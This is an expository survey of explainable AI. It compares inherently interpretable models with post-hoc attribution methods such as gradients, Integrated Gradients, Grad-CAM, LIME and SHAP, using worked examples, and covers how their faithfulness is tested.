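# Post-hoc visualisation and inherently interpretable causal or Bayesian models: how each explains a prediction, and how to choose

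## Two ways to explain a model's prediction

A machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of inputs x and returns a prediction f(x). Training searches for the internal numbers, called parameters, that make the model's predictions fit a set of past cases. For example, a model might estimate the risk of pneumonia from four yes-or-no inputs: fever, cough, low blood oxygen, and age over 65. For a 70-year-old with a cough, low oxygen and no fever, it returns 0.83, with no explanation for the doctor.

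People want explanations for different purposes. Developers want to find mistakes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a radiology case in which a neural network had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which describes the equipment, not a disease. People on the losing side of a decision want to contest it. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give as examples a job candidate suing for discrimination and a bank customer with a low credit limit, who both rely on laws and institutions built on the assumption that somebody can account for the decision. Scientists studying a disease hope to learn about it from the model, and people responsible for safety want assurance that the system works as intended. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, points out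 that nobody may need an explanation where errors do little harm.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners what they had wanted from explanations in a recent project. Of these, 58.8% named understanding patterns in data, the same share named trust, 52.9% named debugging, and only 8.8% named compliance with regulations. The sample is small and consists of people who work with the methods, so it shows little about what patients or loan applicants want.

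### Reading the model, or explaining it afterwards

A model is inherently interpretable if a person can read its structure and parameters as the reasons for its predictions. Suppose the pneumonia model is a points table that gives three points for low oxygen, two for fever, one for cough and one for age over 65, and refers a patient for an X-ray at four points or more. The 70-year-old scores five for her low oxygen, cough and age. Anyone can see from the table that the model would not refer her if her oxygen were normal, because she would score two, but would still refer her if she had no cough.

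Rudin gives a real model that is about as short. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules in data from Florida, though they look like rules a person might have written.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour, computed after training without changing the model. Suppose the pneumonia model is a neural network with thousands of parameters. An analyst runs the same patient through it again with the oxygen input set to normal, and the risk score falls from 0.83 to 0.31. The analyst then tells the doctor that low oxygen accounts for 0.52 of the original score.

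The network in this example is a black box, a model whose computation people cannot follow directly, even if they have access to its parameters. Rudner and Toner think the term is slightly wrong for neural networks, because researchers can look up every parameter and know exactly what the arithmetic is. The difficulty is connecting millions of numbers to anything a person cares about, such as why the model mistook a cat for a dog. Rudin also counts models that a company keeps secret as black boxes. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. From its documentation, she thinks it would be quite readable if its owner published it. Disclosure would therefore solve the problem for COMPAS but do very little for a deep network.

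Explanations can also be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the whole model. The points table is both. The figure of 0.52 is local, because low oxygen might add much less for a younger patient with a fever. Mittelstadt notes that people can hold an entire model in mind only if it has few features and simple relations between them. Size matters less when explaining a single prediction. Rudin observes that a large set of logical rules can still give a short reason for each prediction.

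### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Suppose the hospital adds a text generator to its network and trains it on explanations that doctors wrote. The generator might produce "persistent cough in an elderly patient", and a doctor might accept that even though nothing ensures that it reflects how the network made its prediction. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people may act on it in ways that have legal consequences.

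An inherently interpretable model's explanation is always faithful, because the explanation is the model, but it may not be plausible. A points table that subtracted a point for fever, for example, would be faithful but would seem absurd to any doctor. The absurdity is useful because it would prompt the doctor to check the data.

Researchers cannot simply compare an explanation of a black-box model with the model's reasoning, so they assess the explanation's faithfulness through indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results of such tests can vary between tasks and models, and calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

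Faithfulness is not sufficient either. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe an explanation that names a change that would reverse the decision but that nobody can make. "The model would not have referred you if you were under 65" may be exactly true, but the patient cannot act on it.

### Three questions

People use explanations to answer three different questions: what the model computes, how it behaves across inputs, and how the world works. An explanation that answers one of these well can answer another badly.

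When inputs are correlated, an explanation can describe a network's behaviour well but be wrong about its computation. Suppose that nearly every patient with low oxygen in the hospital's records is also over 65. A simple rule based on age could then reproduce most of the network's predictions on those records even if the network ignored age.

Rudin believes that this happened with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores, with race among its inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race could track the scores even if COMPAS did not use race directly. Rudin cannot rule out direct use, because the company keeps the model secret, but she argues that ProPublica's method could not settle the question. She prefers to call such accounts "summaries of predictions"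 or "trends" rather than explanations.

Questions about the disease itself are even harder to answer from an explanation of the model. The network raises its risk estimate when blood oxygen is low. Giving oxygen through a mask would raise the reading and lower the estimate, but it would not treat the infection. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, distinguishes three functions: the true relation in nature, the model that approximates it, and, for post-hoc methods, a readable function that approximates the model. A scientist who reasons from the explanation to the disease therefore relies on two approximations. Drawing on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, Oh adds that a model by itself can suggest how something might come about, but only outside evidence connecting the model to the world can show how it does. An inherently interpretable model removes the second approximation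 but not the first. The points table shows that low oxygen adds three points, but not whether treating low oxygen would prevent anything.

Answers about behaviour also differ in reach. Let q(x) be the amount by which fever raises the predicted risk for patient x, with the other three inputs held fixed. A typical-case description concerns an average over some sample of n patients:

(1/n) × [q(x₁) + q(x₂) + … + q(xₙ)] > 0

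A worst-case claim concerns every member of a stated set S, rare patients included:

q(x) ≥ 0 for every x in S

One patient in S for whom fever lowers the prediction makes the worst-case claim false. The average may hardly move.

### What "interpretable" means

Researchers do not agree on a definition. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, tabulate the wording of thirteen earlier works. One of them treats "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, Rudin's treats them as rivals, and another makes interpretability depend on the person and explainability on the algorithm. Much of the field does without formal definitions. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed a new method while 11% formally defined what an explanation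 was supposed to achieve. (The shares are rough: in a check of 25 answers, the language model agreed with the researchers 88% of the time.)

Rudin does not think interpretability can have a single definition, because what counts as interpretable depends on the field. She provisionally describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or obeys known structure, such as a risk that can only rise with age. Others go further and deny that a universal mathematical definition will ever exist.

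Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, tried to supply one anyway. Let h be the user's own way of reaching a conclusion, and let τ be a translation from the model's variables into the user's terms. The model f is interpretable to that user if

τ(f(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every x.

The doctor can translate the patient's data into her own terms and then predict, or she can let the model predict and then translate the result. The model is interpretable to her if both methods always give the same answer. Interpretability therefore depends on the user, and it is a matter of degree, since the answers may agree for only some inputs. It is also hard to check when there are many possible inputs. The pneumonia model distinguishes only 16 kinds of patient, so a doctor could check them all in an afternoon. But there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible images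 of ten by ten black-or-white pixels, and agreement on a sample of them doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest.

A year later, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), a group that overlaps with the earlier one, argued that being able to predict a model's outputs is necessary for interpretability but not sufficient. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* adds three conditions: the model discards information irrelevant to the task, its variables mean what the user's words mean, and the user can reason with its form. Even a decision tree, a textbook example of a readable model, fails the test if its inputs are single pixels, because nobody thinks in single pixels. A model that predicts disease when exactly one of two symptoms is present is not interpretable to a student who can only add up weighted points, though it may be to a researcher who knows more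 kinds of formula.

The paper offers the four conditions as a hypothesis. It answers the objection that no universal definition is possible by making the user a variable in the formula, so the same formula can give different verdicts for different users. But the theory takes each user's ways of reasoning as given, so it doesn't settle what a particular doctor can follow, which is a large part of the disagreement.

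*GFGE* (2026) divides the word into five capacities, including understanding a model's mechanism, deriving information about a trained model with an extra method, and understanding the resulting account. It adds that none of the five guarantees fidelity to the model or causal validity. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) offers only provisional definitions and treats opacity as relative to the observer. Sokol and Vogt find even the boundary between inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanation vague. The disagreement matters most for models such as a decision tree with several thousand branches, which is harder to classify than a four-line points table or a network with a billion parameters.

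### Rudin's thesis and the reply

The present debate goes back to Rudin's paper, which circulated in 2018 and was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her central argument is that an explanation matching everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any explanation of a black box must therefore be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust either the explanation or the model.

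Her other arguments are practical. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for it themselves, and many may not know this. The score uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, over half of all questionnaires will contain an error. Engineers also have to troubleshoot the explanation model as well as the original. She criticises heat maps over images because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. She also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate on data with meaningful features. She therefore suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She grants that interpretable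 models take more computation and expertise to build, and that some field might need a black box, though she has not encountered one.

Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" holds in the sense that nothing simpler than the model can reproduce all of it, but a partial statement about the model can still be true. For example, "With normal oxygen, this patient's score would have been 0.31" is exactly true of the network, though it doesn't reproduce the whole network. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept that an explanation of this kind can be perfectly faithful to the boundary between a model's decisions. They also accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for large language models, which have no known interpretable design. Rudin's argument still applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model when users cannot tell where the stand-in fails.

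*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) takes the opposing view that a useful black box can be explained well enough, because an explanation need not replicate the model's reasoning to be useful. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and others rely on them anyway. Scientists also rely on idealisations that are literally false. A doctor who can predict how the output will change when the inputs change has a working understanding of the model, which helps her decide how much weight to give it.

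Their own paper gives a good reason for caution with the example of a manager who cites lack of budget to reject an upgrade but really fears for the manager's own position. Lack of budget is a good reason, but more money would not change the decision. A post-hoc explanation can fail in the same way. If it cites low oxygen when the network relied on age, a doctor who corrects a faulty oxygen reading will expect the predicted risk to fall, and it will not. An explanation can leave out most of a model and still help the doctor, but it has to be accurate about the factor she acts on.

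Oh offers a different defence of post-hoc methods. In science, researchers can use an explanation to form hypotheses, then run experiments to reject the false ones. He limits this defence to models that researchers can access and explanations that they validate. A patient or loan applicant who receives a single explanation cannot test it by experiment.

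## How heat maps and feature scores are computed

A feature attribution explains one prediction by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. For an image, analysts usually draw the scores over the pixels as a heat map, called a saliency map.

The simplest way to score a feature is to change it and measure how much the output changes, as the analyst did by resetting the patient's oxygen reading. This method fails when features interact. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ outputs 6 for the input (2, 3). Setting either feature to zero reduces the output to zero, so each feature scores 6 and the scores add up to 12. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP each treat this function differently. Grad-CAM applies only to networks that process images.

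### The gradient

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature moves slightly from its current value and the others stay fixed:

gradientᵢ(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

The product x₁x₂ has gradient x₂ with respect to x₁ and x₁ with respect to x₂, so the scores at (2, 3) are (3, 2). Raising x₁ by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.03.

An image classifier takes pixels as input and returns a score for each class, such as "dog". Software runs the image forward through the network, then applies the chain rule backwards through the layers to find the gradient of the "dog" score with respect to every pixel. This takes one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels there are, but it requires access to the network's internals. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used such gradients to draw some of the earliest saliency maps. Many maps show only the size of each gradient,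 not its sign, so the reader cannot tell pixels that raise the score from pixels that lower it.

A gradient accurately describes the effect of tiny changes to an input but can mislead about large ones. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. A network's output can flatten in the same way when the network is very confident in a diagnosis, so the pixels responsible for the diagnosis may score close to zero.

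### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to get around these flat regions. The user first picks a baseline b, a reference input such as an all-black image. The software moves in a straight line from b to the actual input x and computes the gradient at many points along the way. Each feature's score is its average gradient multiplied by the distance the feature travelled:

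IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

With baseline (0, 0), the path to (2, 3) runs through the points (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, and x₁ changes by 2, so its score is 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and x₂ changes by 3, so its score is also 3. The scores sum to 6, the change in output between the baseline and the input. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores always sum to this change, a property called completeness. The method also works for the flat function, where the gradient is 1 on half the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the other half, so x scores 2 × 0.5 = 1.

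In practice, the software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Completeness means the scores should add up to the change in output, so if they do not, the user needs more steps.

They tried the method on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores were concentrated on a few pixels that looked like lesions, positive around the edges and negative inside, and they concluded that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary. This is plausible, but the scores alone cannot confirm it. The method gave a firmer result on a chemistry network. Several atoms in one molecule had identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms, so the researchers inspected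 the network's design and found that it forced all atoms of the same type, with the same number of each kind of bond, to contribute identically.

The straight-line path is also a choice, because any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives scores with the right sum, but different paths divide that sum differently. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line partly because it gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that counterexamples have since been found to the original claims of uniqueness, and they offer four other sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies. None of these conditions determines which baseline to use.

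### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on convolutional neural networks, a common design for images. These networks slide many small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing where its pattern occurs. Filters in later layers tend to pick out larger patterns, such as parts of objects.

The software runs the image through the network and keeps the feature maps A₁, A₂, … from the last convolutional layer. For a chosen class, such as "cat", it computes the gradient of the class score for every cell of every map. The average gradient over a map's cells becomes that map's weight, α. The software then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

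heat map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Suppose one feature map has a 4 in its top-left cell, zeros elsewhere and a weight of 0.5, while another has a 3 in its bottom-right cell, zeros elsewhere and a weight of −1. The weighted totals are 2 at the top left and −3 at the bottom right. The heat map shows only the top left, because Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative totals to keep only the regions that support the class. A reader therefore can't tell from the heat map that something in the bottom-right corner counted against "cat".

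For VGG, a widely used image classifier, Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 grid of scores, which the software stretches to the size of the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so the map's smooth outlines come from the stretching and do not show fine detail. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Unlike Integrated Gradients scores, its scores do not sum to any change in the model's output.

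Grad-CAM's main advantage is that it distinguishes between classes. Given a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights the cat when explaining the class "cat" and the dog when explaining "dog", whereas maps of pixel gradients look almost the same for both. But Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a map locating the cat does not make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. Rudin makes the same complaint about heat maps in general.

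### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only the model's outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) starts from the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single input.

LIME first divides the input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels. It then creates many variants of the input by removing components at random, which means deleting words or greying out patches, and runs the model on each variant z. Finally it fits a linear model g to the outputs, counting variants more heavily the closer they are to the original, by minimising

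Σ w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², where w(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D measures distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The linear model uses at most K components to keep the explanation short, and its coefficients are the scores.

Setting removed features to zero gives four variants of the input (2, 3). The product is 6 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. If all four variants had equal weight, the best linear fit would be −1.5 + 3z₁ + 3z₂, where each z is 1 if its feature is present. Each feature again scores 3, but LIME's scores need not account for the whole prediction, and here the fitted model returns 4.5 at the original input instead of 6.

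Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen examples. The scores showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" group. No one could have detected this problem from the accuracy alone. Anyone could confirm it by counting words in the data, so the explanation could be useful without being precise.

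With 5,000 variants, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016 to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, while explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes. Patch scores also cannot express some reasons, however long LIME runs. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no single patch is responsible. The user also has to choose σ and K. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in fitting the linear model. One is the sampling, because two runs on the same input draw different variants and can return different scores.

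### SHAP

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the members and the prediction as the winnings. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes the rule as adding the features one at a time in a random order and recording how much each one changes the output. A feature's score is its average change over all orders.

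For the product with baseline (0, 0), features that have not yet had their turn stay at zero. If x₁ goes first, the output stays at 0, and x₂ then raises it to 6. If x₂ goes first, x₁ gets the 6. Averaging over the two orders gives (3, 3), the same as Integrated Gradients. In general, with d features,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, and the fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

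In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must account for the whole prediction, a missing feature must score zero, and if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score must not fall. The proof takes v, the model's output when only some features are known, as given, but there are several ways to define it.

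Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit, (1, 0), because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value is (½, ½), because neither feature raises the minimum without the other. They write that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

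Computing exact Shapley values requires every combination of features, which means 16 combinations for the four-feature pneumonia model but over a billion for a model with 30 features. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which, like LIME, fits a linear model to a sample of combinations but weights them differently. It gives infinite weight to the combinations with all features and with no features, which forces the linear model to match the original model's output for both. In the product example, this moves the constant from −1.5 to 0 and makes the scores sum to 6.

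TreeSHAP is a faster exact algorithm for models made of decision trees. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

| Method | Runs of the model per explanation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Gradients |
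| Grad-CAM | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | Gradients and feature maps |
| LIME | One forward pass per variant, often thousands | Outputs only |
| Kernel SHAP | Many forward passes per sampled combination | Outputs only |
| TreeSHAP | One calculation over the trees | The trees themselves |

An outside auditor who can only submit cases to a company's model and see the results is therefore limited to LIME and Kernel SHAP. For images, those two methods are practical only when pixels are grouped into patches. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so adding them one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 runs.

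### Choosing a baseline

If the baseline for the product is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the output starts at 1 and rises by 5, so the scores must sum to 5. Along the Integrated Gradients path, the gradient for x₁ averages 2 and x₁ increases by 1, giving a score of 2. The gradient for x₂ averages 1.5 and x₂ increases by 2, giving a score of 3. SHAP gives the same scores, because x₁ adds 1 if it is changed first and 3 if it is changed last, which averages 2, while x₂ adds 2 or 4, which averages 3.

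For the same function and input, the features look equally important against a baseline of (0, 0), x₂ looks more important against (1, 1), and the gradient, which uses no baseline, ranks x₁ first. Sarpong and Commey argue that a method's scores should change with the baseline, since each baseline sets up a different comparison. They fault researchers only for not reporting the baseline or for presenting one set of scores as definitive.

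SHAP usually uses a set of past cases as its baseline, and the choice of cases matters just as much. Lundberg and Lee show that if a model adds up weighted features, and the features are treated as independent, each feature's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its baseline average. The pneumonia points table gives three points for low oxygen. If 10% of the patients in the baseline set have low oxygen, a patient with low oxygen scores 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 for it. If the baseline is instead a set of intensive care patients, 90% of whom have low oxygen, the same patient scores 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. A doctor who saw only the 0.3 might think the model hardly uses oxygen, though it gives low oxygen more points than any other feature.

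Images present a similar problem. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline because it represents the absence of any object. But a pixel that is already black matches the baseline, so Integrated Gradients always gives it a score of zero, even if it is part of a black cat that the model is identifying. Sarpong and Commey call the all-zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image. Blurring has a milder version of the same problem because it barely changes areas that are already smooth.

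### When features are correlated

To compute v(S), SHAP has to fill in the features that are not in S. It can draw their values from the baseline cases regardless of what is already known about the patient, as if the features were independent. This gives marginal Shapley values. Or it can draw them only from cases that match the known features, which gives conditional Shapley values:

marginal: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest) over the baseline cases

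conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over the cases where X_S = x_S

If the features are independent, the two agree. Suppose instead that half the patients in a hospital's records are over 65 with low oxygen, and the other half are younger with normal oxygen. Three networks return a risk of 0.8 for the older group and 0.2 for the younger, so their predictions are identical for every patient in the records. They differ only for the two kinds of patient missing from the records, older patients with normal oxygen and younger patients with low oxygen. The scores for a patient over 65 with low oxygen are as follows.

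| Network | Output: low oxygen, younger | Output: normal oxygen, over 65 | Marginal scores (oxygen, age) | Conditional scores (oxygen, age) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which ignores age | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.30, 0 | 0.15, 0.15 |
| B, which ignores oxygen | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0, 0.30 | 0.15, 0.15 |
| C, which uses both | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.40, −0.10 | 0.15, 0.15 |

The conditional scores give age half the credit even in network A, which never uses it. A patient's being over 65 implies that her oxygen is low, so learning either feature first raises the expected risk from 0.5 to 0.8. Whichever feature comes first in the order therefore gets the whole 0.30. Conditional scores for COMPAS could likewise credit race even if COMPAS doesn't use it, as ProPublica's linear model may have done.

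The marginal scores distinguish network A from network B. For network C, however, they indicate that being over 65 lowers the risk. That result comes from the network's outputs for patients who do not appear in the records, which the training data did not constrain. LIME has a similar weakness, because it runs the model on photographs with grey patches and texts with missing words.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but then suggested treating the features as independent to simplify the calculation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, think the shortcut is right and the definition wrong. They argue that dropping a feature should mean changing the model's input, without inferring anything about the other features. *shapr* (2025) favours conditional averages, arguing that the shortcut's marginal values can mislead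 when features depend strongly on each other, because a model's output for an implausible case has little practical relevance.

The choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the question. Marginal scores are the better guide to what a model computes, so an auditor checking whether it uses age or race needs them. Conditional scores describe how informative a feature is about the model's predictions in a particular population, but they are harder to obtain. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so analysts have to estimate it, and any errors in the estimate carry over into the explanation.

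The terminology is also confusing. According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the popular package shap computes mainly marginal values while the package shapr computes conditional ones, so two analysts can report different "Shapley values" for the same prediction. Some researchers also call marginal values "interventional". *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) explains that this intervention is on the algorithm's inputs and ignores how the features affect each other in the real world.

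### What an author has to report

Sarpong and Commey, whose survey appeared in July 2026, conclude that no feature attribution is free of assumptions. They classify methods by five choices:

- The value function defines the model's output when some features are absent, as in the choice between marginal and conditional averages.
- The reference is the baseline.
- The path is the route from the baseline to the input, which is a straight line for Integrated Gradients.
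- The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs a method such as LIME tries, and how much each one counts.
- The conservation rule applies to methods that pass the prediction back through a network layer by layer, and it fixes what total must be preserved on the way.

If an author omits a choice that applies to the method, readers can interpret the scores in several ways. For example, a saliency map captioned only "Integrated Gradients" leaves out the baseline, the number of steps, and whether the software removed negative scores before colouring the image.

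The survey turns this into a ten-item checklist. Three items define the question: the model and the exact output being explained, what counts as a feature and how the scores were processed for display, and the baseline. Four describe the method: the value function or perturbation distribution, the path or the way of sampling combinations, the mathematical properties that hold, and the size of any approximation error, with random seeds. The last three cover evidence: whether the scores change when the model's parameters are randomised, measures of faithfulness or stability, and the known failures that could apply.

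Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for an illustrative credit model built from decision trees. The output is the probability of default, the features are 14 columns of a table, and the baseline is 1,000 records from the training data. The scores are marginal Shapley values from TreeSHAP, with no sampling error. They disclose in the final item that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71, so the scores may misstate their joint effect. A loan officer who reads this knows to be careful with those two scores, but not how large the error is.

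They propose the checklist and do not claim that the field has adopted it. It would let another researcher reproduce the scores and see which comparison they are based on. The author still chooses that comparison, and a refused applicant may care about a different one, such as how she differs from people with similar incomes who got the loan.

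## Whether the scores reflect the model

An analyst who fully reports their choices should enable another to reproduce the scores for a prediction, but those scores can still misrepresent the model. Researchers test whether scores are faithful to the model by altering the network or its input and checking how the scores or the output change.

### Randomising the network

Replacing a network's parameters with random numbers makes its predictions useless, so a map that explains those predictions should change too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether it does by randomising the layers of trained image classifiers one after another, from the output back to the input, and drawing new saliency maps at each stage.

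Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomised. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. These maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, but an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network, produces very similar pictures.

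Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its map of a bird photograph still showed the bird's shape after the researchers had randomised many layers. Ranking the pixels by the absolute size of their scores also gave an order similar to the original, but ranking them by signed score gave an unrelated order almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Each score includes the pixel's distance from the baseline as a factor, so the input's shape stays visible whatever the gradients are. A reader who sees the map without its signs could mistake a random network's map for a trained network's.

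Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks to memorise shuffled labels for the training images. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the prediction.

A method that fails these tests cannot reveal faults in a network, because its maps would look the same with or without them. Passing proves much less than failing, because a method that coloured the pixels with random numbers computed from the parameters would also pass. Its maps would change whenever the parameters did.

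Other researchers retrain a network from a different random starting point and compare the maps. *Signal or noise?* did this for networks that classify electrocardiograms, and found an average correlation of only 0.52 between maps from networks trained on the same task. The maps may differ because the networks do, since two accurate networks need not compute the same function. The paper instead treats the low correlation as a fault in the maps, on the principle that networks computing the same function should get similar explanations. The result is better evidence against using one network's map to learn about the heart than it is of a fault in the maps. Correlated features make the disagreement worse. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its simulations, the order of two correlated features with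 equal effects flipped about half the time.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

If a map is faithful, removing the features with the highest scores should change the output most. In a deletion test, the analyst removes parts of an image, highest-scoring first, and records the network's confidence after each step. Suppose the network's confidence that an image shows a dog starts at 0.9 and, over five equally spaced steps, reads 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which averages 0.34. With another map, the confidence might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which averages 0.54. The first map seems more faithful because removing its top-scoring parts lowered the confidence faster. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a higher average is better.

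An analyst usually cannot remove a pixel, only replace it with something else. A photograph covered in grey patches is unlike the training data, so the network's confidence may fall because the image is strange rather than because the replaced pixels were important.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information, and most of the original drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the network. This means a deletion test can make a poor map look good if the network has not been retrained on damaged images.

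A good deletion score also doesn't show that a feature is related to the disease. Suppose an oxygen sensor reads too low in cold rooms, and a network uses room temperature to correct the reading. Room temperature is unrelated to pneumonia, but removing it would make the predictions worse. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the deletion test all assign importance to suppressors, and treats this as a flaw. But a high score for temperature describes the network correctly, and misleads only readers who take it as a fact about pneumonia.

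### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, a test that avoids evaluating a network on kinds of images it wasn't trained on. For each attribution method, they scored every image in the training and test sets, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the method has found the pixels that hold the information, the new networks should do badly even though they were trained on altered images.

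They first tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they had removed the 12 useless features.

They then compared 18 methods on three collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks each time. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. The best methods made 15 maps from slightly noisy copies of an image and took either the variance of the scores or the average of their squares. Averaging the 15 maps without squaring the scores did worse than using a single map.

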